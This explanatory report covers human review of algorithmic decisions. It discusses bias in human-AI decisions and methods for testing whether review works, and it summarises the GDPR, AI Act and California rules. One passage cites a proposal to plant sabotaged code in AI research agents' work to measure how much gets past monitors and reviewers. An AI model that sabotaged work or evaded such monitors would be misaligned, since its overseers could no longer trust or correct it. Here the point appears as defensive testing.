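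The gap in percentage points shows how many more people are harmed, here 90 more in every 1,000 eligible claimants in group B than in the other group. The ratio better shows that something still treats the groups differently, since it doesn't shrink just because errors become rarer for everyone. If an agency publishes both groups' error rates, readers can calculate either measure.

The caseworker could produce the results in the third row even if she were equally careful with both groups. Suppose she clears 90% of the wrong flags that a document disproves and 10% of the rest. If such documents exist for 62.5% of group A's wrong flags and 37.5% of group B's, perhaps because more people in group B are paid in cash, she will clear 60% of group A's wrong flags and 40% of group B's.

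### A pattern that no single file shows

It might seem that a caseworker who handled the whole queue would eventually notice that the model was harder on group B. She might not, even with a perfect memory. Suppose the 400 correct flags divide between the groups like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 7,900 | 2,100 |
| Flagged | 810 | 540 |
| Flagged wrongly | 570 | 380 |
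| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 70% |
| Share of eligible claimants flagged | 7.5% | 20% |

In her queue, flags are wrong equally often in both groups. The difference lies in how many eligible people the model left alone, and those people never reach her. She might notice that group B makes up 40% of the queue, but that means little unless she knows that it makes up only 21% of claimants. Even then, she can't tell whether the model is over-flagging group B or whether more of its claims are ineligible. (In this example, both are true.)

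To find out, the agency needs to count the claims from each group and thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged claims to see how many were flagged wrongly. About 99% of unflagged claims are eligible, so it can make a rough estimate by treating them all as eligible. This gives wrong-flag rates of 7.4% and 19.6% for the two groups, close to the true figures.

These figures would help whoever can change the model or its threshold, but not the caseworker deciding a claim. A flag on someone in group B is no more likely to be wrong than a flag on someone in group A, so the claimant's group gives her no reason to clear it. It would help her more to know which kinds of evidence lead the model to flag claims wrongly.

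The caseworker's own leanings are hard to detect for the same reason. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision can rarely prove that automation bias swayed a reviewer, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. The same is true of prejudice. In a month with 100 flagged claims, the caseworker might see 42 wrong flags from group A and 28 from group B. If she cleared 40% of group B's wrong flags instead of 60%, the difference would be about six claims, which could be chance. The agency would need to combine data from several months or several caseworkers to draw a conclusion.

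### Experiments with biased advice

People can also add their own disparity to the model's. Green and Chen (2019) reported some of the early evidence in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The model for defendants predicted who would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. It used age, type of offence and three facts about the defendant's record, but not race.

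Green and Chen set three tests for people using the scores: they should predict more accurately than they would alone, be able to judge their own accuracy and the model's, and respond to the scores without racial or other bias. Almost every way of presenting the score improved accuracy, but none passed the other two tests. In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score disproportionately raised their predictions of risk for Black defendants. A model's fairness statistics would not reveal this bias, because it comes from how people use the output. The participants were laypeople, and Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers may behave differently.

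*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington and Indiana University study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, looked at biased advice. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who picked only qualified candidates therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

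The first round had no advice. In the other rounds, participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these to be even-handed, moderately biased or completely one-sided. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. The results for well-paid jobs were:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
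|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants treated the groups about equally. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They departed from the advice significantly only when it was completely one-sided, and then only about a tenth of the time. Results for low-paid jobs were similar, though participants resisted one-sided advice slightly more.

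The study doesn't show that people would pass over a much stronger candidate because an AI recommended someone else. The qualified candidates were equally good by design, so following the AI never meant rejecting a better person, and a participant with no reason to prefer either group might reasonably let the recommendation break the tie. But much of shortlisting consists of close calls, and a bias that changes the outcome only in those cases can still exclude many people. It would also be hard to see in any single vacancy, because the three choices would look reasonable.

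The researchers also recruited participants online and discarded about a third of the rounds, partly because some participants chose the unsuitable candidate and partly because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants. Few real recruiters work under the experiment's conditions. At Jobindex, where recruiters could search beyond the algorithm's list, their choices were more balanced than the algorithm's.

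### Professionals who had been warned

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants.

The applicants were 528 real people who had done two tasks. In one they added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. In the other they received money and decided how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

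One group of professionals decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used all six facts and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third received them from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the second group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate, and told the third that its AI would prevent discrimination.

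The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, so the warning seems to have made little difference. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

Even this weak influence changed who got picked. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

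Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups. So the fair AI didn't reduce the influence of people's prejudices, but people didn't use either AI to act on them more effectively. These results support a more limited claim than the paper's conclusion that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them.

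"Fair" also meant only that the model wasn't given gender or nationality. The researchers first tried software that adjusts a model to treat groups more equally, but couldn't get satisfactory results for both at once. Removing both lowered the model's measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%, and income or education could still carry some of the same information.

The participants in the Washington study copied the AI far more closely than these professionals did, probably because the Washington candidates were interchangeable, while the European applicants differed in ways that the professionals had opinions about. But the AI's bias affected the final decisions in both studies. Neither study gave participants a way, such as a reference or a phone call, to learn something about an applicant that could show a particular recommendation was unfair. Both therefore tested whether people resist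 biased advice when they have little to rely on except their own sense of fairness.

### The Kentucky judges

Real decisions by judges in Kentucky show how a disparity can arise even when hardly any individual judge treats the groups differently. After an arrest, a judge there decides in a phone call of a few minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that officials scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a 12-question checklist, which asked, for example, whether another case was pending. The checklist involved no machine learning. Judges heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

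In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail. Judges could still depart from the recommendation by saying a few words.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 142,000 decisions from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the control group. Before the change, about 30% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail, and the rate was nearly the same for white and Black defendants. The recommendation raised it by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Afterwards, white defendants were released without money bail more often than Black defendants with identical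 risk scores.

Albright calculates that if judges had always followed the recommendation, 94.8% of white defendants and 91.5% of Black defendants would have avoided money bail. This 3.3-point gap comes from differences in their risk scores. The actual rates were 46% and 36.7%, so human discretion nearly tripled the gap, to 9.3 points. It also left more than half the defendants of each race facing money bail, instead of fewer than one in ten.

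Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the racial difference shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

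Two invented judges show how this works. Each treats Black and white defendants exactly alike:

| | White defendants | Released without money bail | Black defendants | Released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Second judge | 300 | 90 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Both | 1,200 | 540 (45%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |

An auditor who checked either judge for racial bias would find none, yet Black defendants do worse overall because more of them come before the stricter judge. A benefits agency with several offices could have the same problem if the office that serves most of group B clears fewer flags. To detect this, the agency would have to compare offices as well as caseworkers. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) also reported enormous variation in how closely judges follow such recommendations.

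Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political cover, because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges in racially mixed counties may have felt that it protected them less. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The pattern persisted after Albright allowed for the judge's race, gender and experience, the competitiveness of local elections and the crime rate, but something else about those counties could explain it.

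The 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently not been doing, so the racial difference could partly reflect how they responded to that requirement. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates the effect of the recommendation separately and leaves out the section on race.

Other evidence from courts is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a Virginia study in which judges' departures from a sentencing algorithm were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. They also describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it, either overall or across racial groups. The trial covered 1,891 cases, so it could have missed a modest difference between groups. A review of 21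 articles found little sign that risk scores affect racial groups differently, though few of the studies were of high quality.

### When people narrow the gap

Reviewers can also reduce a model's bias. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers more than halved the racial gap that the screening algorithm would have produced alone. Reviewers can do this by using what they know about a case, distrusting a piece of data, or deliberately making allowances for a group.

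Knowing the context helps most when the model's mistakes about a group have an innocent explanation that a reviewer can discover. If irregular deposits in group B are often gifts from relatives, a caseworker who knows this can ask for a letter from the relative, and so clear more of group B's wrong flags without letting through more ineligible claims. But a caseworker who knows only how people in group A live will recognise group A's innocent explanations more readily, and widen the gap between the groups. The professionals in Gaudeul's interviews thought their strength was assessing an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, but the experiment gave them no chance to show it.

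Distrusting the data helps only if the reviewer knows which data to distrust. Suppose a model counts how often the agency has investigated a claimant before. If staff used to investigate group B without good cause, the count for a claimant in that group reflects the staff's behavior more than the claimant's, and a caseworker who knows this can disregard a flag based on it. A general warning that the model may be biased, like the one Gaudeul's professionals received, does not identify which data to distrust.

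People may also look for bias in the wrong direction. In the Washington study, some participants said the recommendations weren't important to them. One-sided advice that matched familiar stereotypes, such as recommending White candidates for well-paid jobs, changed these participants' choices by only about 4% on average, while one-sided advice that went against the stereotypes changed them by about 49%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people are on guard mainly against the biases they have heard of. In Amsterdam's live pilot, the welfare model was biased against Dutch applicants and women, which few caseworkers would have been watching for.

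Wilson, Sim and colleagues also tested whether a reminder about bias would help by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. For well-paid jobs, these participants were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. Individual comparisons weren't statistically significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their choices. If the effect is real, it probably comes from having bias in mind, and nobody has shown that it would last through a working week.

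Deliberate correction is the most direct method, but it can have odd results. Suppose the caseworker decides to clear 80% of group B's wrong flags by demanding less evidence of eligibility from that group. If she is no better than before at telling wrong flags from right ones, the signal detection formula implies that she will also clear about 24% of the group's correct flags, up from 10%. She spares 76 eligible people and pays about 23 more ineligible ones, which is a clear gain given the agency's costs.

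But relaxing her standard for everyone would help group A too. Wrongful refusals would fall to 1.5% in group A and stay at 4% in group B, so 114 more eligible people in group A would keep their benefit than if she relaxed the standard only for group B. Yet the ratio between the groups would rise from 1.33 back to 2.67. An agency that judged its review by the ratio alone would prefer that she relax the standard only for group B, even though those 114 people would then lose their benefit.

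A better way to help group B is usually to find out which kinds of evidence lead to its wrong flags and treat that evidence sceptically in every claim. Group B benefits most because it has more of those flags, and the caseworker doesn't need to know anyone's group. If the model's errors can't be traced to recognisable kinds of evidence, the agency has to change the model.

### Whose idea of fairness?

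All this assumes that the reviewer knows what a fair result would be. She could apply the standard of the company that built the model, her employer's, the law's, or her own, and these may conflict.

Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring model whose maker promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the model selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised 80%. The employer might still consider the selection fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the reviewer isn't bound by the maker's percentage and should look to EU non-discrimination law. However, courts applying that law have relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so the reviewer can't just look up a threshold.

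The benefits model could likewise pass one test and fail another. Its maker might promise that flags will be equally reliable in both groups, and 30% of flags are correct in each. The agency might aim to keep the gap in wrongful refusals to 5 points or less, and it would succeed if the caseworker cleared 60% in both groups. A claimant in group B could still object that she is 2.67 times as likely as someone in group A to lose her benefit by mistake.

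Reviewers seem to follow their employer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who saw their role as representing the employer's point of view. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first, and they weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their attitude is unsurprising in people whose employer can dismiss them. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to stop their own organisation if it wants or tolerates discriminatory results.

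That doesn't justify telling reviewers to follow their conscience, because the same professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who each apply their own standard will also treat similar cases differently, as the Kentucky judges did, and a claimant's benefit shouldn't depend on which caseworker reviews the case. The model maker is also poorly placed to set the standard, because it doesn't know the agency's claimants and isn't accountable to them.

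That leaves the organisation to set the standard, within the limits of the law. It can publish the standard, apply it in every office and defend it to the people affected. It should also give reviewers a way to object without going through the manager whose targets they are questioning. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The fairness experts whom Gaudeul and colleagues consulted wanted organisations to review overrides for signs of bias.

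The guidance has to be about things a reviewer can see. An instruction to keep the gap below 5 points is useless to a caseworker deciding one claim, because no decision on that claim can meet or violate it. The agency's managers have to turn the target into rules for individual cases, such as not treating gifts from relatives as earnings, and then check the rates to see whether the rules are working.

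## Testing whether the review works

An agency that has to show that its review works will usually produce a log of signed decisions and an override rate. The log proves only that somebody clicked a button. The override rate says little more by itself, because three reviewers who each override 2% of 1,000 recommendations can be doing very different work:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled |
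|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 (90%) | 2 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 16 (8%) | 4 |
| Good model, reviewer who overrides at random | 20 | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 |

The override rate is more useful once the agency knows how often the model is wrong, because a reviewer can't correct more mistakes than the number of decisions she overrides. At the benefits agency, 950 of the 1,350 flags are wrong. If the caseworker overrode 2% of the flags, she would correct at most 27 of the 950 mistakes, or less than 3%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate, and says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing.

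Some overrides also don't change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but don't provide it, and suggests checking past cases to see whether reviewers could alter the outcome. The benefits agency could take 20 claims that the caseworker cleared and check whether the claimants got their money. If a supervisor reinstated half the flags, the caseworker's recorded override rate is twice the rate of overrides that took effect.

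### What to measure

The agency needs four things:

- the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects
- the share of right recommendations that she spoils
- both of these shares for each group of claimants
- the harm that remains after her review, compared with the model alone and with the person alone

The first two are the 60% and 10% from the earlier account of how reviewers detect errors. The last comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from the others. On the costs used before (1,000 for a wrongful refusal and 400 for a wrongful payment), the errors among the flagged claims cost 950,000 if the model decides and 396,000 after the caseworker's review. Suppose she decides the same claims without seeing the flags and makes 300 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful payments, which cost 324,000. Her review more than halves the cost of the model's errors, but the agency would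 do better to hide the flags from her.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to achieve it, each more demanding than the one before: people can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. The caseworker catches errors but does not meet the third standard.

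There are four main ways to get these figures, listed below from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The stronger ones mostly cost more or take longer.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long used software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it.

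The benefits agency could run such a test as follows:

1. Start from the agency's list of mistakes that the review is there to catch, and add any that came to light on appeal.
2. Copy 60 closed claims from people who proved eligible, change the names, and attach a wrong flag to each. Prepare another 60 in which the flag is right, because a caseworker who cleared everything would otherwise get full marks.
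3. Mix the copies into the queue over several weeks.
4. Count how many flags of each kind she clears, and remove the copies before they affect any payment.

If each copy takes half an hour to prepare and 20 minutes to check, the test costs 100 hours. Suppose that she clears 45 of the 60 wrong flags, or 75%. With p for the share caught and n for the number of seeded errors, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

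p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 64% to 86%. The agency therefore can't tell whether she misses one wrong flag in seven or more than one in three. The uncertainty grows when it divides the 60 errors equally between the two groups:

| | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 of 60 | 75% | 64% to 86% |
| Group A | 25 of 30 | 83% | 70% to 97% |
| Group B | 20 of 30 | 67% | 50% to 84% |

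A gap of 17 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but the interval for the gap runs from 38 points in group A's favour to 5 points in group B's, so the caseworker may treat the groups alike. To measure the gap to within 10 points either way, the agency would need about 280 seeded errors, which it could build up over several rounds. Scores for individual reviewers are also imprecise when they are based on few seeded errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which examines the airport tests, recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough and using a large set of images that represent the items officers have to find.

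A seeded test measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes its designers thought to include. It can also overstate reviewers' performance by making rare errors common. That hardly matters for the agency's flags, most of which are wrong anyway, but errors are rare among the unflagged claims, and a few dozen seeded ones would let reviewers find errors there much more often than usual.

The test above also misses errors that never reach the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal about AI agents that do research inside AI companies, would place flaws such as sabotaged code throughout the agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose the benefits agency inserted 60 mistakes at the start of its process, and 40 reached the caseworker, who caught 30. She would have caught 75% of the mistakes she saw,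 but the whole process would have caught only half of those inserted. The proposal would also measure the time from action to alert, alert to review, and review to remedy. These times would reveal corrections that came too late, such as after a claimant had lost her flat, which the catch rate alone would count as successes.

### Seeding errors in live cases

The agency shouldn't put a false flag on a real claimant's live file. If the caseworker missed it, an eligible person would lose her benefit because of a test. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in university admissions in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. They judged it impermissible to show admissions officers scores that the researchers had knowingly made worse for some applicants, even though the officers made the final decisions.

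Using copies of closed claims avoids that harm but delays real claims. The caseworker could have reviewed 120 real claims in the 40 hours she spends checking the copies. A fictitious claimant also can't answer the telephone, so unless a colleague plays the part, the test measures only what the caseworker can find in the file.

Staff deserve to know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests. Telling them each result afterwards gives them feedback they rarely get from real cases. The agency should also make the copies realistic, because a caseworker who has learned that odd-looking files are usually tests may take less care over a real claimant whose circumstances are odd.

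### A second decision made without the model

Real claims contain mistakes that nobody would think to seed. To find them, the agency can draw 200 claims at random from the caseworker's queue and have a colleague decide each one without seeing the flag, the score or the first decision. A senior officer then settles the disagreements without knowing who made which decision. At 20 minutes each, the second decisions take 67 hours. If the two caseworkers disagree on 40 claims, settling those takes another 13 hours.

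Some disagreement between caseworkers has nothing to do with the model, because two people working without it will also differ. Suppose two unaided caseworkers disagree on 12% of claims, while an aided and an unaided caseworker disagree on 20%. Only the extra eight percentage points could be due to the model's influence. An agency that didn't compare unaided caseworkers with each other would attribute all 20 points to the model.

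The senior officer's verdict is better evidence than one caseworker's opinion, but all three may share a mistaken idea of, say, how self-employed people keep their accounts. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public bodies can check AI systems, gives the same warning about its own experiment, which counted an answer as correct if it matched a label that people had assigned.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

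Later events can show whether a decision was right without relying on anyone's opinion, but often only for some decisions. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 12 of them before trial. The other 40 stay in jail, where they can't commit the crimes she was worried about. If 30 of them would have reoffended, she detained the riskier group, and if only four would have, she detained the safer one, but the court's records would be the same either way.

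Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes can be observed, and this makes some overrides look worse than others. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain and the defendant reoffends, the mistake is public, but nobody can find out that a detention was needless when she overrides a recommendation to release. A court that judged overrides by known outcomes would therefore encourage its judges to detain more defendants.

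The benefits agency can also miss wrongful refusals, because a refused claimant who gives up leaves no evidence that she was eligible. Unlike a court, it can investigate random samples of both the claims it refused and those it paid. If a full investigation takes three hours, 100 of each would take 600 hours. The results would be stronger evidence than a colleague's second opinion, but they would arrive months after the decisions.

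### Showing the advice at random

Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens, but they can randomise whether the judge sees a risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how this works around the problem of missing outcomes. They applied the method to interim data from the Dane County, Wisconsin, trial of 1,891 first arrests mentioned earlier. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history and leads to a recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

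Random assignment gives the judge two groups of defendants who are alike apart from luck. In particular, the same number in each group would stay out of trouble if released. Call that number S. Nobody knows S, but it drops out of the comparison, as these invented figures show:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again | 140 | 130 | −10 |
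| Released and not arrested again | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Had to post bail but would have stayed out of trouble | S − 560 | S − 590 | −30 |

The score reduces the judge's errors by 40 per 1,000 cases: ten fewer mistaken releases and 30 fewer needless demands for bail. The court still doesn't know how many errors she makes in total. The calculation works only if seeing the score in one case doesn't affect how she decides the next, and if the defendant doesn't know whether she saw it, since that knowledge might change his behaviour.

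In the Dane County trial, showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The error rate didn't change significantly, and the judge didn't get noticeably better at overriding the recommendation when it was wrong. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

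No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. They could not know what would have happened if the score's recommendation had been followed in cases where it recommended release but the judge required bail. The range was still narrow enough to show that the score alone would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. Whether the judge or the score is preferable depends on how bad each error is considered. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge is preferable as long as needless bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For preventing missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63 times as bad.

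The same score had a different effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial there with 9,855 cases. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and they were much harsher than the score. They released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 24% when they did. Whether that was an improvement again depends on how one weighs the harms. Showing judges the score generally looks better the more harm one attributes to cash bail.

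Imai and colleagues also point out that a high risk of reoffending doesn't mean that bail would help. Some defendants would reoffend whether or not they had to post it, and for others bail might make things worse. To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had to assume they had seen everything that influenced the judges. That is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere, because the researchers had the same paper files as the judges.

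The benefits agency could hide the flag on a random half of the claims in the caseworker's queue. The trial would add no checking time, and because of the subtraction above, the agency would have to investigate only the claims it paid. But even if it learned every outcome, it would need about 1,250 claims in each half for a good chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 30% to 25%. That is nearly twice as many claims as the model flagged.

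### When there is no right answer

A university can't check whether it admitted the right applicants, because it weighs many things that have no common scale. Lee and colleagues therefore asked whether admissions officers would decide differently about the same applicant if they saw a different score, which can be answered without knowing the right decision.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models used the same kinds of information and were about equally accurate, but one was trained on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. They gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Because neither model was known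 to be worse, this avoided the ethical objection to showing officers deliberately bad scores, though Lee and colleagues accept that receiving the lower score had real consequences for applicants.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the difference between the scores, as it should have if officers were following them.

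Lee and colleagues say that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. One point matters more here than it would for most decisions, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. An increase of that size, which the experiment can't exclude, would make an applicant about a quarter more likely to be admitted.

The result also doesn't show that the officers corrected anything. They may have weighed the score sensibly and ignored small differences, or they may have barely looked at it, since an officer who never saw the score would also pass this test. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to review early, so officers had less reason to follow it than a caseworker does with a flag.

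An agency can use the method to find out whether its staff pass the model's arbitrary variation on to claimants. The agency should also run a seeded test to distinguish reviewers who rightly discount the model from those who aren't reading its output.

### Effects that change with use

All these tests can produce different results in the first week than after a year. Judges in Virginia, for example, came to use a sentencing score less, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes over time.

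They separate four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for caseworkers who have all been deciding claims for six months:

| Caseworkers' experience of the advice | Right decisions today |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% |
| Have it today for the first time | 70% |
| Have had it on every claim, including today | 64% |
| Had it on every claim until today, when it is off | 55% |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the advice for the first time, here ten points. A short trial would have measured only this effect. The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, here a loss of six points. The two add up to the global effect, a four-point gain from always having the advice rather than never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it. Here it is a loss of five points, which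 the agency would notice if the system failed.

Running the trial for longer doesn't solve the problem if chance decides case by case whether the reviewer sees the advice. She then gets half the exposure that she would have in normal use, and her unaided decisions come from somebody whom the advice has already influenced. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a reviewer who agrees with the model more and more as she uses it. In a long trial, the estimated effect differs from the true one by:

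−(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

Here p is the share of cases with advice, a is the model's accuracy, and b is how much constant use would raise her agreement with the model. At the benefits agency only 30% of flags are right, so a is 0.3. If b is 0.2 and she sees half the flags, the formula gives +0.04. Growing agreement would eventually lower accuracy by eight points, but the trial would measure only four of them, making the flags look better than they are.

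Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning caseworkers, instead of claims, to different schedules for receiving the model's advice. Some caseworkers would always have the advice, some would never have it, some would gain it at staggered dates, and the rest would start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Comparing those who lose the advice with those who never had it would isolate the loss of skill much better than the before-and-after comparison in the Polish colonoscopy study.

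The drawback of the staggered design is that it needs many decision-makers. In one simulation, where use of the model raised agreement by up to 20 points, the design gave more accurate overall estimates than case-by-case assignment only with about 175 or more decision-makers. With a rise of ten points, it needed about 833. A benefits office with a dozen caseworkers is too small for this, but it can repeat its seeded test every few months, showing the model's output on some claims and not on others, and track both results. Repeating the test won't separate the model's effects from those of a change in rules or staff, but it would reveal a decline that a single test at launch would miss.

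### Acting on the results

The agency should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it runs the test, when nobody has a result to defend. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who has to justify an assessment, who can scrutinise it, and what triggers action. The manager who bought the model shouldn't be the one who scrutinises the assessment.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The reviewer misses errors that the file or a telephone call would reveal | Change the review: give her fewer claims, more time or a better screen, then test again |
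| She misses errors that nothing available to her would reveal | Get her new information, or correct the model |
| Her overrides do more harm than good | Restrict them to the kinds of claim where she is usually right, and retrain her on the others |
| She does well, but serious errors bypass her | Change the level of involvement: require approval for more kinds of decision, or sample the claims she never sees |
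| She catches errors early on and fewer with time | Withhold the recommendation on some claims, and repeat her training |
| Large errors or disparities remain after a competent review | Retrain or replace the model, or stop using it for the claims it handles badly |
| Staff do better without the model, even after changes | Stop using it |

The trigger has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the agency wants reviewers to catch at least 70% of seeded errors. If they catch 33 out of 60, the interval is about 42% to 68%, which is entirely below the target, so the agency should act. The interval for the earlier result of 45 out of 60 is 64% to 86%, which includes the target, so the agency needs to test reviewers with more seeded errors before deciding whether they meet it.

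Where mistakes are severe and hard to undo, waiting for that certainty puts claimants at risk, so a serious suspicion is enough to suspend the model while the agency investigates. The agency may need to suspend it only for some cases. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has made mistakes.

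If the agency stops using the model, it will also find fewer ineligible claims, and it can estimate how many fewer in advance. Its caseworkers can check 900 claims in 300 hours. About 45 of those claims will be ineligible if they pick at random, compared with about 267 if they pick from the model's flags. A manager who first learns these figures after a failed test will be tempted to keep the model and dispute the test.

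## What the law requires of the person in the process

A woman in group B applies to the invented benefits agency, and the model flags her claim because she receives money at irregular intervals. A caseworker looks at the summary for four seconds and clicks "refuse" without opening the letter in her file that explains the money came from relatives.

Whether that refusal is lawful depends on where the agency is. These are the main rules on the person's part in such decisions, as they stood in December 2026:

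| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Applies since May 2018 | A person with a real part in the decision, unless an exception allows automation |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | In force since 5 February 2026 | If no person had a meaningful part, usually a human review on request |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for benefits, hiring and credit | A system that people can understand, override and stop |
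| California's rules on automated decision-making | In force since 1 January 2026, with existing users given until 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who meets three conditions, or else notice and a way to opt out or appeal |

### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the loss of a benefit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

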